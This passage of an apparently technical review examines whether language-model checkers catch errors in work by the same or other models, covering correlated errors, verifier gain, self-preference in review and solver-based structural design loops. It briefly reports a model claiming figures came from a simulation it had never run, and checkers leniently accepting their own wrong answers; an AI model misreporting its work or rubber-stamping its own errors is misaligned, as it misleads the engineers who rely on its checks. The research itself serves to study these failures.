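The same counts also give the share of A's failures on which B succeeded, which matters when choosing a checker. It was 8.0% when B was the same model as A, 12.7% when B was a model of similar ability from a different company, and 2.8% when B was a smaller, weaker model from the same company. Even the different company's model failed on 87% of the tasks that A failed, so most of the overlap in failures did not require shared weights.

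The handoff explains some of this overlap. Agent B worked from A's output, so an error by A could make B fail too, as in a cascading failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran smaller experiments in which the agents worked on each task without seeing one another's output. In one of these, with about 1,300 tasks per arm, they counted the tasks that at least one of two agents failed. Both agents failed 83% of those tasks when both ran Mistral Small, and about 64% when one ran the model from a different company. Changing the model made a larger difference here than it did with the handoff.

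Two of the three agents in that experiment ran Mistral Small in every arm, whichever model the third used, so they served as a control. The overlap between those two stayed between 83% and 85%. It would probably have changed if the tasks or the computing service had differed between arms.

All three models were small, and the settings made repeated errors more likely. Answers were limited to 160 tokens, roughly 120 words, which left little room for reasoning. The models also ran at a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable words almost every time, so two copies of a model produce nearly the same text, including any mistakes. Mistral Small failed on almost 40% of these fairly simple tasks, far more than a leading model would.

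In another arm, agent A ran a stronger model, xAI's Grok 4.5, and failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks. Agent B, which ran Mistral Small, failed on 113, partly because it received better work from A. Joint failures fell to 1.7% of tasks, mostly because A seldom failed. B failed on all 33 tasks that A failed, so none of the improvement came from B catching A's errors. This does not prove that a weaker model can never catch a stronger one's errors, because there were few failures and B worked from what A handed it.

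### The effective number of votes

Some systems use a whole panel of models and average or count their judgements. The effective number of votes expresses how much independent information such a panel contains. If n independent votes each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger:

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would have this same variance:

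n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0, all n votes count in full. With ρ = 1, the panel is worth one vote, however large it is.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. On the main set of 1,000 sentence pairs, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives

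9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

A panel of eighteen such models would be worth about 2.35 effective votes, and adding more models could not raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. For a designer and a checker with the same correlation, the formula gives 1.44 effective votes. Kohli obtained between 2 and 2.5 effective votes for nine models on two other sets of sentences and on a test in which models chose the better of two answers.

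All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and on 29 of these they all gave the same wrong label. They were unanimous on 319 items in total, so about one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong. Independent models with the same accuracy would have produced an incorrect unanimous verdict only about once in 5,000.

Changing the wording of the instructions or the order of the labels made almost no difference to the effective number of votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it from 2.18 to 1.94. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a model family than across families. The correlation was 0.437 for two OpenAI models and nearly the same for two Meta models, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different families. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.603.

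Such correlations could arise because some items are hard for every model, even if the models are not similar. To test this, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human labellers had disagreed, and simulated models that made independent errors within each group. A majority vote of the simulated models was right on 94% of items, compared with 72% for the actual panel. Difficulty measured this way explained only about 7% of the gap, or 13.5% with ten groups instead of three. The real share could be higher, because items that people find easy may still be hard for models.

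Kohli also made a rough comparison with people, in which ten human labellers were worth about 5.8 effective votes on the main set, corresponding to an average correlation of 0.08. This is not strong evidence that models share more errors than people do, because the people also supplied the answer key. If most of them shared a misunderstanding, it would have become the correct label and could not count as an error. The calculation also drew each label independently from the replies to that item, so it accounted for some items being harder for everyone, but not for habits that particular labellers shared.

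Yuxiang Wei and colleagues compared models with people on scientific peer review, a task closer to design checking. They submitted the study for publication in December, and Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes it. Eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Together, the models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. This result comes from a direct comparison with people rather than the formula for n_eff, but it leads to a similar discount.

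The eight reviews together left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. These omissions resemble the forgotten snow load in the earlier example. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The study measured agreement with people, who may be wrong, and the count of missed weaknesses excludes real faults that only the models noticed.

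The effective number of votes uses only the average correlation between pairs, so it cannot show how often a whole panel fails together. In a comparison of 67 models, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models failed together on open-ended mathematics, programming and science questions 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as pairwise correlations implied. When the same science questions came with answer options, at least one model almost always got the answer right. With options, a lucky guess by any model prevents a complete failure. A structural calculation has no list of options, so multiple-choice tests may make a panel of checkers look safer than it would be in an engineering office.

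### Why a different family may help so little

Kohli found that a model's maker had little effect once the models were different, and so did Bhardwaj and colleagues. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) examined why in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They gave 15 open models from five families the same true and false claims and counted how often two models both accepted a false one, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". They call this false agreement.

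They also obtained verdicts from probes, small statistical programs that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. False agreement occurred on 13.3% of false claims with the models' written answers and on 9.1% with probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as strongly correlated as those of the written answers.

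Gorbett and colleagues used the probes to compare pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for same-family pairs and 0.26 for different-family pairs, but false agreement was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9%, compared with 9.8%). With another type, the correlation was also lower for different-family pairs, but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

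The formula for joint failures shows how this can happen. Suppose two models from the same family each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36. Both accept

0.2² + 0.36 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.098,

or 9.8% of the false claims. If a model from another family is equally accurate and reduces the correlation to 0.26, the figure falls to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 26% of false claims instead of 20%, the figure is 9.8% again. Individual pairs in the experiment ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an engineer would learn far more from testing a particular pair than from knowing which companies made the models.

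Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some false agreement without an answer key. They paired each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two was true. If two models both accept "this section can resist the bending moment" and, when asked separately, both accept "this section cannot resist the bending moment", they must have shared an error. In the experiment, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in the written answers. This method misses cases in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, which a false belief in the weights could easily cause.

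### From solving to checking

In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, two copies of a model failed together more often than two different models did, but even different models failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Sharing a model therefore explains only part of the overlap between copies. No comparable experiment has measured the effect of sharing a model for leading models on engineering work.

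These results apply most directly to recalculation. In a review, the checker sees the finished work, so models that make the same errors when solving a problem may not miss the same errors when checking it. In the retail and finance experiment, for example, an agent could fail by leaving out a compulsory disclaimer. A model that forgets the disclaimer when writing a message may notice that it is missing when comparing a finished message with the list of rules.

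Seeing the finished work can also lead a checker to accept an error that it would not have made itself. Suppose that a designer makes an error on each of 100 tasks, and that the checker would have failed 60 of those tasks if it had solved them itself. The checker's miss rate in review could still vary. If it recognises 30 of those 60 errors and wrongly accepts 10 of the other 40, it misses 40%. If it recognises only 6 of the 60 and wrongly accepts 20 of the other 40, it misses 74%.

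Goel and colleagues found indirect evidence that the two kinds of failure are related. They had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose pattern of answers resembled its own. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B rated the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although the smaller Qwen had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Llama 51%.

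Similar models also tend to have similar accuracy, but the link between similarity and higher scores remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for this, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. This suggests that judges are lenient towards errors they would make themselves. But the scores are averages over right and wrong answers, so they do not show which errors a judge accepted. A direct test has to give the checker finished work containing natural errors, then compare how often it misses them on tasks it fails itself and on tasks it can solve.

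## Whether a checker notices the errors of its own model

The third step in the case against a same-model check is that a model checking finished work fails to notice the errors it would make itself. Researchers have tested this by asking models whether finished answers, including some of their own, are right.

The third step does not always hold. In one experiment described below, GPT-5.5 repaired almost two thirds of its own failed programs in a fresh session. For a design check, the important quantity is how many more errors an equally able checker with different weights would catch than the model checking its own work.

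### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems, ranging from Sudoku and school mathematics to general knowledge and graduate-level science. Its main results on checking come from 21 of these models, all of which had been trained further after learning from raw text. The checker saw the problem and the designer's answer, reasoned in writing, and then judged the answer correct or incorrect.

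One study compared same-model, same-family and cross-family checks. Some of the cross-family pairs were closely related, because the models in the DeepSeek family were versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model. This probably makes the cross-family results closer to the same-family results than they would be with unrelated models.

Lu and colleagues measured the benefit of a check by what they call verifier gain. Suppose that the designer keeps producing answers to a problem until the checker accepts one. In the long run, the share of accepted answers that are right equals the checker's precision, so

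verifier gain = precision − designer's accuracy.

If the designer is right with probability a, and the checker accepts right answers with probability t and wrong answers with probability m (its miss rate), then

precision = at / [at + (1 − a)m].

If a designer is right 70% of the time and a checker accepts 95% of right answers, a miss rate of 37%, as in the earlier same-model example, gives a precision of 0.665/(0.665 + 0.111) = 86%, a gain of 16 points. A miss rate of 19%, as in the example with a different model, gives a precision of 92%, a gain of 22 points. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often gives no gain.

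Lu and colleagues tested the formula on 144 designer-checker pairs, giving the designer up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted gains tracked the actual gains, more closely after ten attempts than after three.

Checks by the same model produced the smallest gains. Among the newer reasoning models, checks by another model in the same family produced larger gains, and checks by a model from a different family produced the largest. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

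When the designer and checker were different models, the checker still accepted more wrong answers the more the designer's solutions resembled its own. Lu and colleagues found this across 24 same-family and 108 cross-family pairs, using a language-analysis program to score how similar two models' solutions were. The finding is a simple correlation, so differences in ability between the models may explain part of it.

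### Why strong models gain little from checking themselves

Reasoning models may gain little from a same-model check because they already check their work while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". Such phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. This measure is crude, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything, but the difference is very large.

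On this explanation, when Qwen3 gives a wrong answer, it has usually already checked that answer once and missed the error. The model may be as strict with its own answers as with others and still miss most of its remaining errors, because it has already removed the ones it could find. Stewart's simulated concrete designers likewise removed most of their arithmetic errors before a checker saw the work. Either way, an engineer with access to only one model gains little from having it check again.

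The comparison also mixes the effect of sharing a model with the effect of the designer's ability. A strong model that checks its own work is checking a strong designer, while the designers it checks in the cross-family setting are weaker on average. If a designer is right 90% of the time, a check can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, compared with 50 for a designer that is right half the time. The strong designer's few errors also tend to be on hard problems, where any checker would struggle. A same-model check could therefore look weak even if models were no worse at judging their own work than other models' work.

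### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Every kind of check produced larger gains on some tasks than on others. The gains were largest for Sudoku, for logic puzzles in which the solver assigns true or false to variables, and for mathematics problems at school and competition level. A completed Sudoku is quick to test, like the factors of 8,051 in the earlier example. The gains were smaller for questions about general knowledge, social science and natural science, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. The checker also has no simple shortcut for matrix multiplication and has to work out the product again.

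In a structural calculation, confirming that a chosen beam resists 123.5 kNm is like checking a Sudoku, but whether 2.5 kN per square metre is the right load for the room is more like a knowledge question.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found a similar difference when models judged their own answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the judgments of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.886. A simpler score, based on the probability the model assigned to its answer when generating it, reached 0.753. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the simpler score did better than the self-check, as one would expect if the model had learned some of those misconceptions.

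### The crossover comparison

To separate the effect of sharing a model from competence and difficulty, an experimenter can use a crossover comparison, in which two models, A and B, each check both models' errors. Let m(A, B) be the miss rate when B checks A's errors. Suppose that this miss rate is the sum of how hard A's errors are to spot, how weak B is as a checker and, if the designer and checker are the same model, a penalty s. Then

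s = ½[m(A, A) + m(B, B)] − ½[m(A, B) + m(B, A)].

Each model appears once as designer and once as checker in both brackets, so difficulty and competence cancel out, leaving only the penalty. In the earlier example, the same-model check missed 37% of errors and an equally competent different model missed 19%, a penalty of 18 percentage points.

Adding the parts together is a simplification. If one model's errors are so hard to spot that every checker misses nearly all of them, a same-model penalty can raise the miss rate only slightly.

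### Claude and GPT-5.5 as reviewers

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected the data for such a comparison in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. They gave 116 medium and hard programming problems, all published after both models' training data ended, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the Codex coding tool. Each model wrote a program for every problem, then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer could not run the program and had to return either the original or a corrected version. Hidden tests then checked whether the returned program was correct.

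Claude's drafts passed on 106 problems and failed on 10, and GPT-5.5's passed on 83 and failed on 33. The percentages in the table follow from the published counts of drafts that changed from failing to passing or from passing to failing.

| Designer | Checker | Wrong drafts repaired | Wrong drafts still wrong | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 (79%) | 21% | 5 of 83 (6%) |
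| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 (64%) | 36% | 6 of 83 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 70% | 13 of 106 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 70% | 3 of 106 (3%) |

Claude left 70% of its own wrong drafts uncorrected, compared with 21% for GPT-5.5. Claude's errors seem to have been harder for both models to correct, since GPT-5.5 also left 70% of Claude's wrong drafts uncorrected. The gap between the first two figures therefore may not mean that Claude is especially blind to its own errors.

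GPT-5.5's own errors show a difference between the checkers. GPT-5.5 left 15 points more of them uncorrected than Claude did. This could be a penalty for checking its own work, or it could reflect Claude's greater skill, since Claude solved 91% of the problems at the first attempt and GPT-5.5 solved 72%. The crossover comparison allows for both:

s = ½(36.4 + 70.0) − ½(21.2 + 70.0) = 7.6 points.

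On average, a same-model check missed about 8 percentage points more of the errors than a check by a different model. Xiang and colleagues do not report this figure, which is calculated here from their published counts. Ten Claude errors are too few to settle the question. If GPT-5.5 had repaired one more of them, the estimate would be about 13 points, and if it had repaired one fewer, about 3.

Repairs are also an imperfect measure of whether a reviewer notices errors. A reviewer may see that a draft is wrong but fail to fix it, and in a design check that objection would still be useful. Or it may write a working program without having found the fault in the old one. Xiang and colleagues did not test how many of the failed problems each model would have solved on a second attempt without seeing the draft. At least one of Claude's 26 repairs only removed formatting marks that had kept the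 test program from reading GPT-5.5's answer.

GPT-5.5's total rose from 83 correct programs to 104 after Claude's review and to 98 after its own. Claude's total stayed at 106 after its own review and fell to 96 after GPT-5.5's. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already done more checking while writing, the same explanation Lu and colleagues give for reasoning models. Claude took 86 seconds per draft on average, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5.

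### Six models that judged one another's errors

A much larger crossover comparison, *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found that models were clearly worse at noticing their own errors, though it used weaker models and a very different task. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, such as where an abnormality was or which organ a scan showed. All six then judged each of the 20,394 wrong answers in fresh sessions, without being told which model had written it, for a total of 122,364 judgements.

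Jin and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed some checkers to be more lenient than others and some designers' errors to be easier to accept. After these adjustments, all six language models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a checker would accept half of other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it would accept 70% of comparable wrong answers of its own, and 8.53 means 90%. The counts from Xiang and colleagues give an odds ratio of only about 1.5, with the same uncertainty as before.

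A model might also accept its own errors simply because it favors its own way of answering. To test this, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge 1,200 answers, half right and half wrong. On average, the models accepted their own wrong answers about 18 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers about 10 points more often than other models' right answers. The gap was 7 points larger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2 to 12).

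So more than half of the penalty in this test could come from a general preference for familiar answers, and the rest was specific to errors. Either part can let a wrong calculation through a design check, though the two may need different remedies. Rewriting the work in a neutral style might reduce a preference for familiar wording, but it would not correct a false belief. The results for individual models were too uncertain to show which ones had the error-specific part.

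Jin and colleagues also tested a check close to recalculation. The model answered the question again without seeing the earlier answer, and the check passed if the two answers agreed. This check accepted between 83% and 95% of wrong answers, depending on the set of questions, while an ordinary review by the same model accepted 68% to 76%. Among 1,503 wrong answers examined more closely, the new answer was correct in only 8% of cases and repeated or fitted the old error in 76%. This supports the earlier argument that recalculation can be more vulnerable than review when one model does both jobs. The gap may be smaller for calculations that end in a number, because some of the medical questions had only two possible answers, so two wrong answers always matched.

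A narrower question worked better. When the old and new answers disagreed, the model had to name a visible feature that would distinguish them. It then looked for that feature in a separate session, without seeing either answer, and what it found determined whether the original answer was kept. Averaged over all the models and question sets, this reduced the miss rate from about 73% to 40%. But judging from the published averages, the models also rejected 38% of correct answers, up from 16%. An engineer could use the same idea by asking the model what on the drawing would show whether a beam's ends can rotate, and then having a fresh session look for only that.

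These models were poor checkers in general, and their verdicts were wrong almost half the time even in ordinary reviews. Many of the errors were also misreadings of an image, which a model may repeat more often than errors in a written calculation. The experiment is good evidence that a same-model penalty exists, but the size of the penalty it measured is a poor guide to how large the penalty is for leading models that check engineering work.

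### Correct work that a checker rejects

GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's 106 correct programs and repaired only 3 of the 10 wrong ones. In one case it replaced a working method with a new one that failed the hidden tests. The prompt made this more likely because it asked every reviewer for a final program, without a separate step to decide whether the draft needed any change. In a design office, the checker should send an objection back to the designer instead of silently replacing the calculation.

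A low miss rate can also be misleading, because a checker that rejects nearly every program will miss few faulty ones. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether correct and faulty versions of the same programs met their written requirements. On one set of short programming tasks, GPT-4o accepted 3.7% of the faulty programs and rejected 35.9% of the correct ones. When it also had to explain its verdict, it accepted none of the faulty programs but rejected 74.1% of the correct ones. When it had to propose a fix as well, it rejected 87.9% of the correct programs.

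In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) found the same tendency in reviews of hardware designs, which engineers write as code before making a chip. Twelve models reviewed 114 correct and 114 faulty designs. Together they rejected correct designs 325 times and missed faulty ones 59 times. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty designs but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. The best models rarely made either error. Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, missed 3.5% of the faulty designs and rejected 1.8% of the correct ones.

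Mahmud's results may explain why asking for an explanation worsened Jin and Chen's results. Their prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. In Mahmud's tests, three of the weaker models became 11 to 16 points more accurate, mostly by raising fewer false alarms, when they were told to trace the design step by step and write their reasons before the verdict. The instruction to trace the design did not help if the verdict came first. Accuracy changed little for models that already reason at length before answering.

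Repeating the review did not help either. Mahmud had each of three models review every design five times and took the majority verdict. All five verdicts agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs, and accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. Most of these checking errors were therefore consistent across runs rather than random.

### Two reviews by one model, or one by each of two

An engineer who can run two reviews may be able to use both a same-model and a cross-family check. Song compared the possible pairs, using the 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 and the 150 planted errors described earlier. The full experiment had 900 review sessions. The reviewers were Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

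A single review by GPT-5.4 (average F1 about 32%) was not significantly better than a single fresh review by Claude (about 29%), the model that had produced the work. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from another company, had no advantage over Claude, scoring between 24% and 27%.

Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors, however. Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors in its first run and 64 (43%) in two runs combined. GPT-5.4 found 64 in a single run, including 35 that Claude's first run had also found, so one run of each model found 85 (57%). The 14-point difference between using both models and running Claude twice was statistically significant (p = 0.006). The two models were still not independent, because independent reviews with the same success rates would have found about 96 errors together.

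The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using different models, since GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors in one review as Claude did in two. Song compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 on the 145 errors for which all the reviews had worked. The mixed pair found 82 and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). A crossover comparison would help to separate capability from the effect of sharing a model, but it would require work produced by GPT-5.4, and all the work in this experiment came from Claude.

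The results also varied with the type of work. On programs, Claude's fresh reviews had the highest F1 score, at 41%, compared with 30% to 37% for GPT-5.4. On technical documents, GPT-5.4 scored 41% to 42% and Claude 25%. All six conditions with a different model did better on documents than all four with Claude. Song did not test these differences for significance, but they suggest that a pair of models that works well on calculation code may not work well on a written design statement.

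A different model raises false alarms of its own. Song attributed 9% of the incorrect findings by GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models to gaps or biases in the reviewer's knowledge, though the classification relied on keywords and nobody verified it. Most often, the reviewer had objected that a real feature or tool did not exist. A structural checker could similarly reject a correct clause because its training data ended before the clause was published.

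The data have several problems besides the excluded run and the mixture of languages. Song left out fourteen failed sessions with the other models. The scoring program could credit a reviewer for pointing to the right line even if the description of the fault was wrong, and Song did not check its decisions by hand. The three sets of Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the best set. The mixed pair's advantage does not depend entirely on that choice. Over all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%. But these combinations reuse the same few runs, so they are not separate experiments.

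### Planted and natural errors

The errors in Song's experiment have another limitation, which affects many studies of checking. Claude Opus 4.6 planted the errors and recorded the correct answer for each, so it had the information needed to recognise them, at least when it wrote that record. The experiment could not include errors that came from Claude's own misunderstanding, which are the ones a different model should help most to catch.

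Such a test mainly measures the ordinary miss rate q. A same-model check can do well on the test but much worse on real work, where the designer and checker may share a false belief.

Natural errors can be harder to spot than planted ones, even for a checker unrelated to the designer. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 hardware designs. The natural errors came from attempts by versions of Qwen to write the designs, and each planted error was a single changed operator in a correct design. The twelve reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural errors (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). None of the reviewers was a Qwen model, so shared weights with the designer do not explain the difference. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, while a natural error is in code that the model generated to look right.

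An experimenter cannot estimate β just by subtracting a checker's miss rate on planted errors from its miss rate on natural ones, because part of the difference may be due to natural errors being harder. A crossover comparison with natural errors avoids this problem because both checkers review the same errors.

Experimenters are also unlikely to think of some natural errors. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) describes an illustrative database in which a model has to count the sites in one state that hold a chemical. The model counts the rows whose location column names the state and gets 2. The correct answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in the site's identifier. The query is valid and the arithmetic is right, so neither reveals the error. The file-store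 error in the beam example has the same form.

Venkat and Anjali also tested several ways to predict which database answers were right. In the system they examined, agreement among five answers from GPT-5.1 provided most of the useful information. Adding one answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the prediction on one set of questions.

Experimenters plant errors because natural ones are hard to collect. GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model inserted errors into programs for *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of faulty code. The paper explains that researchers often cannot find out which code a model wrote and have little access to companies' programs. Carefully planted errors can be realistic. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), judges with more than five years of Python experience could not reliably tell planted errors from natural ones. But the checker's own model would not necessarily make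 an error that looks natural to a programmer.

Song also looked at natural errors, in a published data set with 649 wrong and 251 correct responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model had checked its own responses, and Claude 3 Opus had checked both models' responses. A same-model check combined with a check by Claude found only 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong responses than two same-model checks with different prompts (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2). The mixed pair found more of the errors in GPT-4's responses and fewer of those in Llama 2's. Its false alarms differed in the same direction, so it may just have objected more readily to GPT-4's responses and less readily to Llama 2's. These models date from early 2024 or before and are far weaker than current ones, but the 14-point advantage that Song measured with planted errors did not reappear with natural ones.

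## Structural calculations and the limits of recalculation

Most of the checking experiments so far used computer programs, medical images or hardware designs. Structural calculations have an advantage over many of these tasks because an ordinary analysis program, called a solver, can do the arithmetic. A solver takes a description of a structure and its loads, calculates the forces from the equations of mechanics, and gives the same answer every time. It shares no weights with a language model, so it can check the model's arithmetic independently. But it does not check the description, so if the designer leaves out a load or describes a support wrongly, the solver calculates the forces from that incorrect description.

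### Three errors in one beam

A steel beam spans 6 m and rests freely on a support at each end. It carries a permanent load of 10 kN/m, including 3 kN/m of floor finishes, and an imposed load of 15 kN/m from people and furniture. With the factors 1.35 and 1.5, the design load is

w = 1.35 × 10 + 1.5 × 15 = 36 kN/m,

and the largest bending moment is

M = wL²/8 = 36 × 6²/8 = 162 kNm.

The table shows three ways in which the designer might get a lower figure.

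| Error | Calculation | Moment | Below the correct value by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits swapped | 162 copied as 126 | 126 kNm | 22% |
| Finishes left out | (1.35 × 7 + 1.5 × 15) × 6²/8 | 144 kNm | 11% |
| Ends taken as fixed | 36 × 6²/12 | 108 kNm | 33% |

All three errors are unsafe. The rolled section in the first beam example resists about 139.5 kNm, so it would pass a check against the incorrect moments of 126 or 108 kNm but is too weak for the correct 162 kNm. It would probably not fail in ordinary use, because the loads without safety factors produce a moment of only 25 × 6²/8 = 112.5 kNm. A correct design would resist at least 1.44 times that moment, and this section resists 1.24 times. The error uses up part of the margin for overloading and weak material, so the finished building may show no sign of it.

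None of the three results looks absurd either, so Stewart's simulated designer would probably have accepted them all.

If an engineer enters the beam in a solver with 36 kN/m and simple supports, the solver returns 162 kNm and exposes the swapped digits. If the engineer copies the designer's load without the finishes, the solver returns 143.8 kNm, which agrees with the designer's sheet. With fixed ends, it returns 108 kNm, which also agrees with the sheet. A checker could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation of the design.

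### What solvers have changed

When GPT-5 was OpenAI's newest public model, two engineers at San Diego State University compared ChatGPT with hand calculations in STRUCTURE magazine, a journal for practising structural engineers. They set it five problems on statically indeterminate structures, in which the forces depend on the stiffness of the members as well as on equilibrium. ChatGPT received a picture of each structure and made three separate attempts. When its answer differed from the hand calculation, the engineers checked their own result by a second method.

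ChatGPT was often wrong, sometimes by a large margin, and it could fail on a problem it had solved in another attempt. But it read the lengths, loads and supports correctly from the drawings. Its weakness was the calculation, which a solver can take over.

The comparison is now dated. ChatGPT wrote and ran a Python program for each problem, so many of the errors probably came from the method or the program rather than the arithmetic. On one problem it used three different methods in three attempts. Because the results varied so much, a second run would have revealed many of the errors. The engineers recommended using AI to prepare the input for established analysis programs, and several systems published in 2026 do this.

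Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, measured the benefit of pairing language models with a tested solver on 20 problems. Each problem asked for the probability that a structural part would fail, given uncertain loads and strengths. Versions of Google's open model Gemma 4 set up each problem and chose a method, and the solver did the calculation. The median error in the failure probability was 3.8%, compared with 76.6% when the main Gemma model answered directly.

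The model gave the direct answers without tools or a separate reasoning stage, so they understate what a current model can do. In one of them, it wrote that its figures came from a simulation it had run, although it had no means of running one, so a checker needs to see the solver's own output.

### How two 2026 systems divide the work

Two systems from 2026 give the language model and the solver clearly separate jobs. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework...*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a design loop on single members and small frames. In *Vibe Building*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested PE-Loop on whole buildings.

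| | Luo and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | DeepSeek V4 in the main tests | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash, GLM 5.2 Fast or Kimi K3 |
| The model's job | Turn a written request into dimensions and materials, then revise them | Read the brief, choose the structural system, then revise it |
| Solver | OpenSeesPy | OpenSeesPy |
| What ordinary code checks | Deflection, stress and slenderness against limits from Chinese standards | Sway, twisting, stiffness and other limits from the code for the site |
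| Main test | 44 beams, trusses and frames, 10 runs each | 130 concrete buildings, 3 runs each with each model |

In the design loop, the solver analyses the language model's first proposal and a program compares the results with the limits. If the beam bends too far, the next prompt includes the amount by which it exceeds the limit and an instruction to deepen the section or use a stronger material. The model revises the design and the solver runs again, for up to ten rounds. A second loop then tries to improve designs that already comply, for example by using less material.

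The loops raised the share of designs that complied from 56.8% to 98.6%. The gain came from continuous beams, trusses and frames, since the simpler beams had all complied from the start. About six of the 440 runs still ended with a design that broke a limit. These were all frames that needed a different layout, which the loop could not change, and the system marked them as failed.

Luo and colleagues also replaced DeepSeek V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on five cases, and every design still complied. The sample is small, but the result is plausible because a solver detects an undersized beam whichever model proposed it. For this kind of error, it hardly matters whether the designer and a checker would share weights.

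The 98.6% measures only whether designs complied under the loads and supports in the language model's description, as judged by the same program that guided the repairs. Luo and colleagues recognised that a model might misread a request, for instance by confusing one span with the total length. Their system therefore tests whether the description contains nodes, at least one restraint and properly applied loads. A beam with wrongly fixed ends can still pass these tests, as can one whose load omits the weight of its finishes.

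The system also shows the user a preview of the dimensions, supports and loads before the analysis, and a person could notice either error there. But in the experiments a script gave the default response whenever a user would normally decide, so the results do not show how often people would notice.

PE-Loop gives the language model even less control. A program first searches 45 column sizes, from 0.30 m to 2.50 m, for the smallest one that satisfies the limits. If even the largest column fails, the language model chooses another change, such as adding a concrete core or a wall, and the search starts again. The system can run the solver up to 15 times, and it accepts a design based only on the solver's results.

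Between 77% and 91% of PE-Loop's designs passed, depending on the language model. The coding agent Codex, which could call the same solver but decided for itself what to submit, passed 83% of the time with GLM 5.2 Fast and 14% with Qwen3.8-Flash, although some of those failures were timeouts. Another coding agent, Claude Code, did better than PE-Loop with GLM 5.2 Fast, passing 87% of the time compared with 77%.

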